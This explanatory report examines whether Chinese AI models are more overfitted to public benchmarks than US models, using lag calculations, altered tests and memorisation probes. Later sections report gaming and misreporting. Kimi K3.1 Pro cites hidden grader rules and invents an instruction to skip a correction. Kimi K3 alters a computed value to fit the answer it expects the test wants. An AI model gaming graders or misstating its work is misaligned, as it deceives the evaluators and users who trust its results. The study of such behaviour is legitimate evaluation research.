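# Do Chinese AI Models Lose More Ground on Held-Out and Fresh Tests?

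## What the lag in months measures and how overfitting could shrink it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or security puzzles, and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a large language model. On many public benchmarks, the leading Chinese models, from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, score close to the best US ones. Analysts turn such scores into a lag, which is the time since a US model first reached the level that the best Chinese model has now.

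In spring 2026, two sets of tests gave very different lags for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) read DeepSeek's published scores as putting the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, US models that were then about two months old. On CAISI's own test suite, which included some non-public tests, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own claim was more modest than CAISI's reading of its scores. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, likewise took the report to mean parity with US models about half a year old. The discrepancy to explain may therefore be two to five months rather than six, which is still large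 when the longer lag is only eight.

Overfitting to benchmarks, the usual suspected cause, means scoring higher on known tests than on equally hard unseen ones. People who raise it tend to conflate three claims: that Chinese models are overfitted, that they are more overfitted than US models, and that the published lag is too small. Chinese models could be overfitted, but no more so than US models. The published lag could also be too small even if neither claim about overfitting is true, because a model can do worse on unseen tests for other reasons.

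### Known tests and unseen tests

A model can overfit to a benchmark in two ways. Contamination means that the test's questions, answers or hidden checks are in the training data. Benchmark-targeted training, often called benchmaxxing, means training on material made to resemble the benchmark, without its actual items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and links each kind to different evidence. A contaminated model may reproduce complete test items that were not in its prompt. Targeted training leaves weaker evidence, a high score that doesn't carry over to altered or newly written versions of the test. Contamination can also cause that drop, so the drop alone doesn't show which one happened. The distinction hardly matters for the size of the lag, but it matters a good deal for how one judges the developer.

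To measure either, testers need tasks that the model cannot have practised on. In a held-out test, they keep the items from developers and the public. This is difficult with a closed model, because the tester usually has to send the tasks to the servers of the company that owns it. A semi-private test is an unpublished one whose items a few outside parties may have seen in this way. CAISI's suite includes one, a set of abstract puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and CAISI ran it on cloud machines it had set up itself, so this exposure probably favours US companies, if it favours anyone.

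A fresh test avoids the secrecy problem because its items first appeared after the developer had collected the model's training data. The same test may not be fresh for later models. A mathematics contest from February 2026 is fresh for a model released in 2025 but may be stale for one released in April 2026.

### Reading a lag off a chart

The lag is the number of months between the release of the best current Chinese model and the earlier release of the first US model to score at least as high. On a plot of score against release date, it is the horizontal distance from the Chinese model back to the US frontier, which rises each time a US model beats all earlier ones.

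Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates this lag for every day since 2023. It scores models on a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it has been since the leading US model scored no higher, treating scores within one index point as equal. The largest lag in the series is 14 months, reached in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The mean is seven months. Between Chinese releases the lag grows by a day every day, so some of its ups and downs only reflect when models were released.

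The lag varies with the method used to measure it. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. By that method, open models trailed by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 on private ones. The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind, counting a model as level if the older closed model was not significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score would have made the lag six months.

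The slope of the frontier converts points into months. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024, so one point is worth about 26 days. Now suppose that overfitting adds c points to the Chinese model's score and u points to the scores of the US models on the staircase. If the staircase is close to a straight line with slope b, then

measured lag = true lag − (c − u) / b

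With c = 3, u = 1 and b = 14 points a year, overfitting hides two points of the gap, or about 52 days of lag. When c = u, it hides nothing, however large both are, because the Chinese model's score and the staircase have risen by the same amount. If US models were more overfitted than Chinese ones, the published lag would be too long. The same two points hide more time when the frontier rises more slowly. For models that do not reason at length before answering, Epoch AI puts the rise at 6 points a year, and at that rate two points would hide four months.

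The u in the formula belongs to the older US models at the point where the horizontal line meets the staircase. A lag of seven months compares a Chinese model with a US model released seven months earlier, so only the Chinese model's training could have included benchmarks published between the two releases. Some of c − u may therefore come from the difference in release dates rather than from any difference in how the two countries' developers behave.

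### The extra drop

A model's drop is its score on a public test minus its score on a matched unseen one. Suppose a US model scores 80% on a public test and 70% on a matched held-out test, while a Chinese model scores 78% and 60%. The drops are 10 and 18 points, so the extra drop, the Chinese drop minus the US one, is 8 points. The Chinese model trails by 2 points on the public test and by 10 on the held-out test.

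If the Chinese model had fallen to 68% instead, it would have been about as overfitted as the US model, and the public benchmark would have measured the gap between them accurately.

A study therefore needs four scores, and many have only two. Qin and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 software tasks and then on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek's score fell by 13.3 points and Kimi's by 15.8. If the modified tasks are no harder, these drops are some evidence that both models are overfitted. But the comparison included no US model, so it can't be used to calculate how much more the Chinese models dropped.

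US and Chinese models' scores could be inflated by similar amounts, which would leave the lag unchanged. An unsigned project page from SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, illustrates this pattern. It reports that developers' own scores average 5.0 points above independent ones, with no significant difference between US and Chinese companies. The page is a weak source, and it compares scores by who ran the test rather than by whether the model could have seen the test beforehand.

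Sample size is probably a bigger problem. Each of the four scores has sampling error. With 100 tasks per test and independent errors, the extra drop of 8 points in the invented case would have a standard error of about 9 points, making it indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 tasks per test, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Giving both models the same tasks reduces the error, since models tend to fail on the same ones, but an extra drop of a few points on a small benchmark still deserves little weight.

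### Why points mislead near the ceiling

A drop of one percentage point changes a model's odds of solving a task more near 100% than near 50%. A fall from 95% to 90% cuts the odds from 19:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.1. A fall from 60% to 50% is twice as large in points but cuts the odds from 1.5:1 to 1:1, a factor of only 1.5. If the US model made the first fall and the Chinese model the second, the Chinese model would lose 5 more points, but the US model would lose more in odds. In the earlier invented case, the Chinese model loses more by both measures. Its odds shrink by a factor of 2.4, and the US model's by 1.7.

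CAISI handles this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that originated in educational testing. In the version CAISI chose,

p = σ(θ − δ)

where p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. The odds of success work out at e^(θ − δ), so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by about 2.7. The fitting procedure takes the full table of which models solved which tasks and finds the values of θ and δ that match it best. CAISI then reports θ on a stretched scale on which 200 points triple the odds. In its later report on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI describes 400 points as a tenfold increase,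 which is the same scale after rounding. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes an index built on IRT too, with a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark.

The formula has no term for whether a model has seen a task before, so overfitting can affect its estimates. If every model has memorised a task, the fit lowers the task's difficulty, δ, and the models' abilities stay the same relative to each other. Equal overfitting therefore cancels out, as it does in the formula for the lag. If only the Chinese models have memorised the task, most of their extra score goes into their ability estimates, θ.

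IRT also has problems with AI data. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard IRT tools were developed for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers, far more items, and abilities that may bunch together. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro is based on 35 models. The ranking may well be sound, but small differences in θ deserve some caution.

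### Other reasons for a larger gap on unseen tests

Item difficulty is the easiest rival explanation to overlook. Suppose two models with no overfitting score 95% and 90% on a public test, and the unseen test is hard enough to divide each model's odds of a correct answer by nine. The first model falls to 68% and the second to 50%, so the second loses 13 more points even though both models' odds fell by the same factor. This is the best reason to check any extra drop in odds before attributing it to overfitting.

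Chinese models may also have narrower skills. *Interconnects*, a newsletter on AI models, predicts that open models will struggle in areas such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is more private than it is for code, though it acknowledges that the evidence so far is very limited. Measured lags vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities, longer than the four months on its general index that spring. Narrow skills are different from overfitting. If a company trains heavily on contest mathematics and its model does equally well on next year's contest, the model is not overfitted, even if it is bad at accounting. An unseen test can distinguish overfitting from narrow skills only if it covers the same skill as the public test.

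Model size could produce a similar pattern. DeepSeek trained two versions of V4, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion, on nearly the same amount of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash matches Pro on several agent benchmarks but trails it on knowledge and harder tasks. A difference in overfitting is unlikely to explain this, since one company built both. Chinese and US models may differ in the same way, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took roughly 16 times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

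Scores also depend on the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, prompts, and token and time limits. Hosting matters too, because a company that serves an open-weight model with the wrong settings can make it look worse than it is. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and gave all models the same agent software and token budgets. Reproducing a question-and-answer score rules out gross hosting errors, but it is weaker evidence about agent tasks, where a common harness may suit one model better than another. CAISI notes that its scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for such reasons.

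Finally, a developer chooses which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek could have picked the ones V4 Pro did well on, even if it hadn't trained towards any of them, whereas CAISI committed to its suite before seeing results.

### Nationality and open weights

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and the US frontier models are closed. Epoch AI says the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. In its estimate for open-weight models, it also warns that they tend to do worse on private benchmarks, "plausibly because they more aggressively hillclimb on public benchmarks", meaning their developers push harder for public scores. If that is right, a larger drop for DeepSeek than for OpenAI's closed models may reflect the business of releasing open models and have little to do with China.

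US open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4, can help separate the effect of open weights from that of Chinese origin. They are weaker than the best Chinese models, so each should be compared with a Chinese model of similar ability. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, well below Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 but close to Z.ai's GLM-4.6 at 141.4. If gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.6 lost the same amount on the same unseen test, and both lost more than a closed US model of similar ability, the extra drop would be attributable to open weights. Closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus can be used to check whether Chinese models lose more even when their weights are closed.

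## Rewritten and altered copies of public tests

The most direct way to measure a drop is to write a second, equally difficult version of a public test and run the same models on both. A badly hosted model or an unsuitable harness lowers both scores, so most of the effect cancels out when the scores are compared. The effect of narrow skills cancels out too, because both versions test the same skill. Differences in difficulty do not cancel out, and an altered copy can easily be harder than the original.

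### When the copy is harder

*SWE-Touch* (2026) deliberately makes SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, harder by adding edits from a simulated user that conflict with the task. An AI agent has to notice that someone else has changed the code. Across nine models, the mean score fell by 7.7 points, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end. Scores also fell on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote from scratch, which limits contamination. A model that had never seen any of these tasks could lose points in the same way.

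The IRT formula from the previous section shows when a harder copy matters. In that formula, θ − δ is the logarithm of a model's odds of solving a task. Suppose familiarity with the public version adds m to this number, and the altered version is harder by h. Then

log-odds on the public version = θ − δ + m

log-odds on the altered version = θ − δ − h

fall in log-odds = m + h

One model's fall therefore reflects both its familiarity with the original test (m) and the added difficulty of the altered copy (h). If a Chinese and a US model take both versions, the difference between their falls is (m_China + h) − (m_US + h), and h cancels. The extra drop can therefore be a fair measure even when the copy is harder, as long as the comparison uses odds and the alteration is equally hard for both models.

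The second condition can fail. The conflicting edits substantially reshuffled the ranking of the models, which would have stayed about the same if the edits had lowered every model's log-odds of success equally. Noise or differences in familiarity could explain some of the reshuffling, but the more likely reason is that some agents are better than others at rechecking code that a user has changed. A Chinese model could show an extra drop on such a test because it is worse at that skill.

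Altered copies can also miss overfitting. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions. The small model then matched GPT-4 on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. A model trained this way might keep its high score on a copy that changed only the wording. A small drop is good evidence against overfitting only if a model relying on memorisation would get the altered questions wrong.

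### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) starts from GSM8K, a public set of word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. Human writers produced about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. To keep the difficulty similar, the researchers matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. When tested, people mostly couldn't tell the new problems from the old ones.

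The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 in the later one. Several model families lost ground at almost every size. The first version named two non-Chinese families as examples, Microsoft's Phi and the French company Mistral's models. The frontier models of the time showed little sign of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of GSM8K. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. Some of the models had probably memorised part of the test, but memorisation of the exact text doesn't seem to fully explain the drops.

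The GSM1k results are too old to cover DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3.1. They show that developers outside China have released overfitted models, and that overfitting can vary between developers in the same country. Scores for Microsoft's Phi models dropped, while those for the leading closed US models barely changed. This is roughly what one would expect if model size or releasing open weights mattered more than the developer's country.

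### ArxivRollBench

Writing 1,200 matched problems by hand is slow, and the set is no longer a fresh test once it is public. Liang and colleagues built a system that, every six months, automatically turns passages from newly posted research preprints into three kinds of multiple-choice questions. A model has to put shuffled sentences in order, choose the sentences that fill a gap, or pick the passage that comes next. The researchers use each set, called ArxivRollBench, for one round of testing, then publish it and treat it as a public benchmark.

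The tests seem reasonably stable. The researchers generated one set 32 times from the same articles, and a small Llama model's scores across the 32 versions had a standard deviation below one point. Model rankings also agree fairly well with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, with rank correlations from 0.61 to 0.76 depending on the kind of question.

To measure overfitting, Liang and colleagues pair each private test with a public one in the same subject and calculate what they call a rugged score. For a single pair, with a public score P and a private score Q, it is

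rugged score = 2 × (P − Q) / (P + Q)

which is the drop divided by the average of the two scores. The full measure averages this over all the pairs and adds a similar term for tests that have no partner.

The pairs match on subject but not on difficulty. Solving a mathematics problem and reordering sentences from a mathematics preprint are different tasks, and they need not be equally hard. The two models with no overfitting in the previous section, which fell from 95% to 68% and from 90% to 50% on a harder test, would have rugged scores of 0.33 and 0.57. The weaker model would look far more overfitted only because it is weaker. Since the best Chinese models usually trail the best US ones, comparing average rugged scores by country could show a larger drop for Chinese models even if they were no more overfitted. Comparing models of equal ability would be fairer, though one of them might still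 be better at reordering sentences.

Liang and colleagues also distinguish contamination from "biased overtraining", in which a developer improves a model in the tested subjects and neglects the others. They measure it by how much a model's scores vary across the private tests. Biased overtraining is closer to narrow skill than to overfitting.

The paper cites reports of contaminated training for Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, so suspicion has fallen on both American and Chinese developers.

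### Changing the right answer

Some alterations keep a question almost the same but change its correct answer. A model that has memorised the original question will tend to give the old answer. That error is more specific evidence of memorisation than an ordinary drop in score, because a model that finds the new question hard could go wrong in many ways.

TecnoAndroid's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash sotto accusa* describes a small case from October 2026. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, had made a suspiciously large gain on AA-Omniscience, a test with about 6,000 questions, only 600 of them public. A tester known as Binkg slightly changed one of the public questions so that a different answer became correct. Binkg reported that every other model tested answered the altered version correctly, while M3.1 Flash gave the original answer, even at its maximum reasoning effort.

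Binkg suspects that MiniMax collected the non-public questions from its own servers when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran an earlier MiniMax model on them. The altered question can't test that theory because it came from the public part of the set, which anyone could have trained on. The result is also anecdotal, since it rests on one question from one pseudonymous tester. Repeating the exercise on a few hundred questions and including US models would make it a serious test.

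### MaxxBench and its replication

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied a similar idea to programming in *MaxxBench*, which they published on 20 October 2026. They changed either the requirements or the code the agent starts from in 89 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, then updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes were small, such as requiring filenames in lower case. An agent that reproduces a solution to the original task will fail if the change affects what the new tests check.

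*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that many agents' scores fell sharply, but its summary of the original work gives no figures. When Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the Kimi model on 23 October. That was three days after *MaxxBench* came out, so the original study probably did not include the model, and the altered tasks were very likely new to it.

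Qin and colleagues ran each of the 89 original tasks four times and each altered version twice, using the same local harness throughout. Each model therefore made at most 356 attempts at the originals and 178 at the altered versions. If all these attempts were independent, the standard error of each drop would be about 4 points. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which could raise it towards 7, although using the same tasks in both versions should lower it somewhat. The drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points are therefore roughly two to four standard errors from zero and are probably real, but the 2.5-point difference between them is too small to distinguish from chance.

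The cause of the drops is less clear. Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may be overfitted to specific benchmarks, but the drops could also occur without overfitting if each alteration simply adds a requirement that the agent can miss. DeepSeek's score on the altered tasks is 82% of its original score, and Kimi's is 81%. Each model would get these scores if it solved the original task as often as before but missed the new requirement in a little under one in five of those attempts, which careless reading of the instructions could cause.

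The drops could also understate how much the models rely on memory. An altered task shares much of its code with the original, so a model that has memorised the original solution may only need to adjust it. The failed attempts would help to show whether memorisation or added difficulty better explains the drops. Memorisation would be the better explanation if the agents mostly produced the behaviour that the original task asked for, even where the new instructions plainly ruled it out. If they made a variety of unrelated mistakes, the altered tasks are probably just harder. The best check on difficulty would be to test a model whose training ended before DeepSWE appeared. It can't have memorised the originals, so any drop would most likely come from the extra difficulty.

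Calculating an extra drop from these figures would require running a US model on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious choice, since Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had just passed it on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. If Astra also lost about 15 points, there would be no extra drop. If Astra lost only 5 points, Kimi's extra drop would be 10.8 points. Even a difference that large might not be conclusive, because its standard error would be about 6 points or more with the same number of attempts. More attempts per task would help a little, but there are only 89 tasks, and a convincing result would need several models from each country.

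The table gives the replication's scores, along with two measures that depend less on where a model started.

| Model | Country | Public score (DeepSWE, 89 tasks) | Altered score (MaxxBench) | Drop | Odds fell by a factor of | Altered score as a share of public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 1.9 | 82% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 2.4 | 81% |

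## Signs of memorised tests inside the models

The drops on *MaxxBench* do not establish whether the models had memorised the original tasks. A more direct check is whether a model can reproduce test text that is not in its prompt. If it can, that is stronger evidence of test material in the training data than a drop in score, but a drop better indicates how many points the material added.

### How the probes work

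A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The loss on a passage measures how badly the model predicted it:

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where n is the number of tokens in the passage and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. A loss of 1.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 30% per token, and a loss of 0.6 to 55%. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so an unusually low loss on a test suggests that the model has seen it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites the 2023 technical report on Skywork, a Chinese model, for this method, and warns that low loss need not mean memorisation. Some questions are simply predictable. A tester can allow for this by writing new questions of the same kind. If the loss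 is 0.6 on the test and 1.2 on the new questions, memorisation is a plausible explanation. If it is 0.6 on both, it isn't.

Researchers can also give a model the first part of a test question and check whether it writes the rest word for word. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could often do this with questions from MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. However, the opening of a question limits how it can end, so a model may guess the rest without having memorised it. Problems published after the model's training are a useful control, because a model that can complete only the older ones has probably memorised them.

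The strictest probe checks whether a model writes out whole test items when the prompt contains no part of them. Suppose a model gives each token of an unseen 50-token question a probability of 30%. It would write the whole question by chance about once in 10²⁶ attempts, so even a single exact match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the question. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, since the model may have memorised text that the prompt doesn't bring out.

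### Four Chinese base models

A base model has been trained on a large body of text but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given a prompt with a few solved questions and one unsolved question, it will usually answer the last one and then keep writing questions in the same format. Qin and colleagues used this behaviour to check four Chinese base models for memorised items from 20 public benchmarks. They disabled the signals that normally end the output, let each model write up to a fixed length, and searched the text for other items from the same benchmark.

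Under their matching rule, an item counts only if the model reproduces the complete question together with any answer options or accompanying passage and the correct answer. Differences in capital letters and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the model must also reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program doesn't count.

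The table gives the share of each test that the models recited under this rule. It also gives the models' average scores over all 20 benchmarks before and after Qin and colleagues marked the recited items wrong. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions, and GPQA contains graduate-level ones.

| Base model | Company | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA | Average score | Average with recited items marked wrong |
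|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Baidu | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo V2.5 | Xiaomi | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |

The most important result is that the four companies' models differ widely. Baidu's model recited most of three tests and a third of a fourth. Xiaomi's recited most of HumanEval and little else. The other two recited under 10% of every test in the table, which counts against the general claim that Chinese models memorise tests.

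After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in test order, including the misspelling "examble" in the first. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote were exact matches, again in test order. Scattered quotations on web pages would be unlikely to produce this, so the training data probably contained the test files themselves or complete copies.

HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but checks programs with more tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but only 6.1% together with their HumanEval+ solutions, most likely because it had memorised the original HumanEval.

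None of this shows that the contamination was intentional. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so a company that collects text from across the web could pick up copies by accident. But DeepSeek and Tencent presumably collected text from much the same web, so contamination on ERNIE's scale was probably avoidable.

Each of the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a test built from pairs of sentences that differ in one word. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can write the other without having memorised it, so Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as leakage. They still marked them wrong when they recomputed the averages. This lowers each model's average by about half a point, which is around a third of DeepSeek's total loss.

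The output limit also varied, from 256 tokens on some tests to 4,096 on GPQA. ERNIE reproduced only 6.9% of MMLU, but its output on that test was limited to 256 tokens. Comparing two models on the same test is therefore fairer than comparing results across tests.

### How many points the memorised items were worth

ERNIE falls from first to last of the four models when the items it recited are marked wrong. This adjustment greatly overstates overfitting because it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every item it recited. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, which is implausibly low for a model that solves 92.6% of another set of short Python tasks.

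A better estimate comes from using the published scores to compare ERNIE's accuracy on the questions it recited with its accuracy on the rest of the same test. On GPQA, ERNIE answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others. It scored 59% overall, about 9 points more than if it had scored 50% throughout. The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test.

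The difference is smaller on the easier tests. ERNIE correctly answered 92% of the recited GSM8K problems and 87% of the others, which suggests its score is inflated by about 5 points. On OpenBookQA the figures are 99% and 97%, which suggests inflation of about 1 point. Marking the recited items wrong had lowered its GSM8K score by 74 points and its OpenBookQA score by 84.

These estimates may be too low, because the items ERNIE didn't recite were probably in its training data too if the data contained whole test files. On MBPP, the other set of Python tasks, ERNIE solved 92% of the tasks it hadn't recited, while the other models scored between 72% and 77% overall. ERNIE's higher score could reflect real skill or memorisation that the 256-token limit hid. The estimates could also be too high if the recited items were easier.

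A memorised solution that passes HumanEval's tests may fail the stricter ones in HumanEval+. MiMo's score falls from 98.8% on HumanEval to 84.6% on HumanEval+, which cuts its odds of success by a factor of about 15. DeepSeek's score falls from 76.4% to 70.7%, which cuts its odds by a factor of 1.3. This fits with MiMo having memorised many solutions and DeepSeek few, although MiMo's factor is imprecise because it failed only about two HumanEval problems.

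These results have limited bearing on the lag in months, because analysts calculate it from finished models, and mostly from newer and harder benchmarks than GSM8K and HumanEval. The results also do little to explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro did so much worse in the US government's tests than in DeepSeek's own. The smaller V4 Flash shows few traces of memorised tests. DeepSeek could have contaminated V4 Pro at a later stage of training, which a probe of a base model can't detect.

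### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Later training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the successful ones. If a developer uses a benchmark's tasks for this, the model can learn what the grader accepts even if the grader's code never appears in its training text.

On 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, a technical report that is not peer reviewed. It concerns Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line. The agent sees each task's instructions but not the tests of the finished work. But the benchmark is public, so a developer can read both.

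According to the summary by Qin and colleagues, K3.1 Pro stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept applying the old rule. This edit is the most telling part of the study because a model that had only guessed a sensible rule should abandon it once the file contradicts it.

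Qin and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules on version 4.0 of the benchmark, with one attempt per task and another language model as judge. While solving 63 tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated an apparent hidden rule on nine (14.3%) and K3 on one (1.6%). If the two models were equally likely to do this, a split as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. The researchers also wrote the start of K3.1 Pro's reasoning in a way that led it to list its instructions. It then stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for K3.

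Some of these may be good guesses. For example, one task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the instructions don't give any. But vocal ranges are standard textbook material, so a model that knows music theory could come up with them.

Another example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about measuring beta activity in food, K3.1 Pro considered a correction to its calculation but left it out on the grounds that its instructions forbade it. The instructions contained no such ban, and the model's reasoning had given a physical reason to include the correction. The answer without the correction fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

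ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the release of its weights, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas. K3 hardly ever stated hidden rules, so K3.1 Pro most likely learned them during this later training. A less damning possibility is that the extra training made it better at guessing what a grader wants.

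This case matters more for the lag than ERNIE's does, because K3.1 Pro is one of the strongest Chinese models. ITHome lists its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score as 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. If K3.1 Pro solved all nine tasks on which it stated a hidden rule, and would have failed every one without the rule, its score without those tasks would be about 51%, well below both US models. The real effect is probably smaller, because it would have solved some of the nine anyway. But a memorised rule could also influence a model's work without appearing in its written reasoning.

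The same list has scores for a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, on which K3.1 Pro gets 38.1%, Opus 5.5 63.3% and Astra 68.1%. K3.1 Pro is therefore level with Opus on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 25 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Overfitting to Terminal-Bench 4.0 would explain this difference, but so would K3.1 Pro being worse at scientific work. The scores appear to be Moonshot's own, so it would be odd to dismiss the unflattering one.

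Qin and colleagues searched only the two Kimi models for hidden rules. Their results are decent evidence that K3.1 Pro is overfitted to this benchmark, but they don't show whether it is more overfitted than Opus or Astra.

### Kimi K3's references to a grader

K3 rarely stated hidden rules, but LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which examines 2,544 runs of the model on biology benchmarks, found it unusually focused on how its work would be graded. K3's published coding scores were close to those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Mythos, but on nearly all of LatchBio's tests it performed at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. This gap could reflect narrow skills as easily as overfitting, because biology and programming are different skills.

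The models' written reasoning is more revealing than their scores. K3 mentioned a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28%, the GPT-5.6 models in 10–14% and Grok 4.5 in none. In one run, K3 calculated a value of 17.49 but reported 17.45, which fitted its guess about the answer the test's designer wanted.

LatchBio then compared two versions of a test, one that made the grading obvious and one with every mention of grading removed. K3 referred to being evaluated in 26% of runs on the first version and 29% on the second, so the wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause. Heavy reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks could produce this behaviour, though LatchBio can't confirm that without access to Moonshot's training data.

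These percentages come from keyword searches, which miss unusual phrasings, so LatchBio regards them as a lower bound. But they could also be too high, because the keywords include phrases such as "required fields" and "synthetic data", which appear in ordinary technical work. The comparison with US models is even less reliable. LatchBio suspects that other models also take the test setting into account but write about it less openly, and if a company shows only a summary of a model's reasoning, a keyword search will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

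Reasoning about a grader also differs from remembering a test. Runs in which models reasoned about the grader tended to score lower than the others, and they used about four times as many tokens. This reasoning doesn't seem to have inflated K3's scores on LatchBio's tests, though it might on a benchmark whose grader is easier to predict.

### Reproduced fixes and looked-up answers in US models

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that found direct evidence of memorisation in US models. The benchmark consists of real bugs from open-source projects, whose maintainers published the fixes long ago. OpenAI concluded that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and US models reproduced some of the fixes. It said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. The reproduced fixes are the same kind of evidence as ERNIE's recited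 HumanEval solutions, but the two studies used different methods, so their results can't show which country's models had memorised more.

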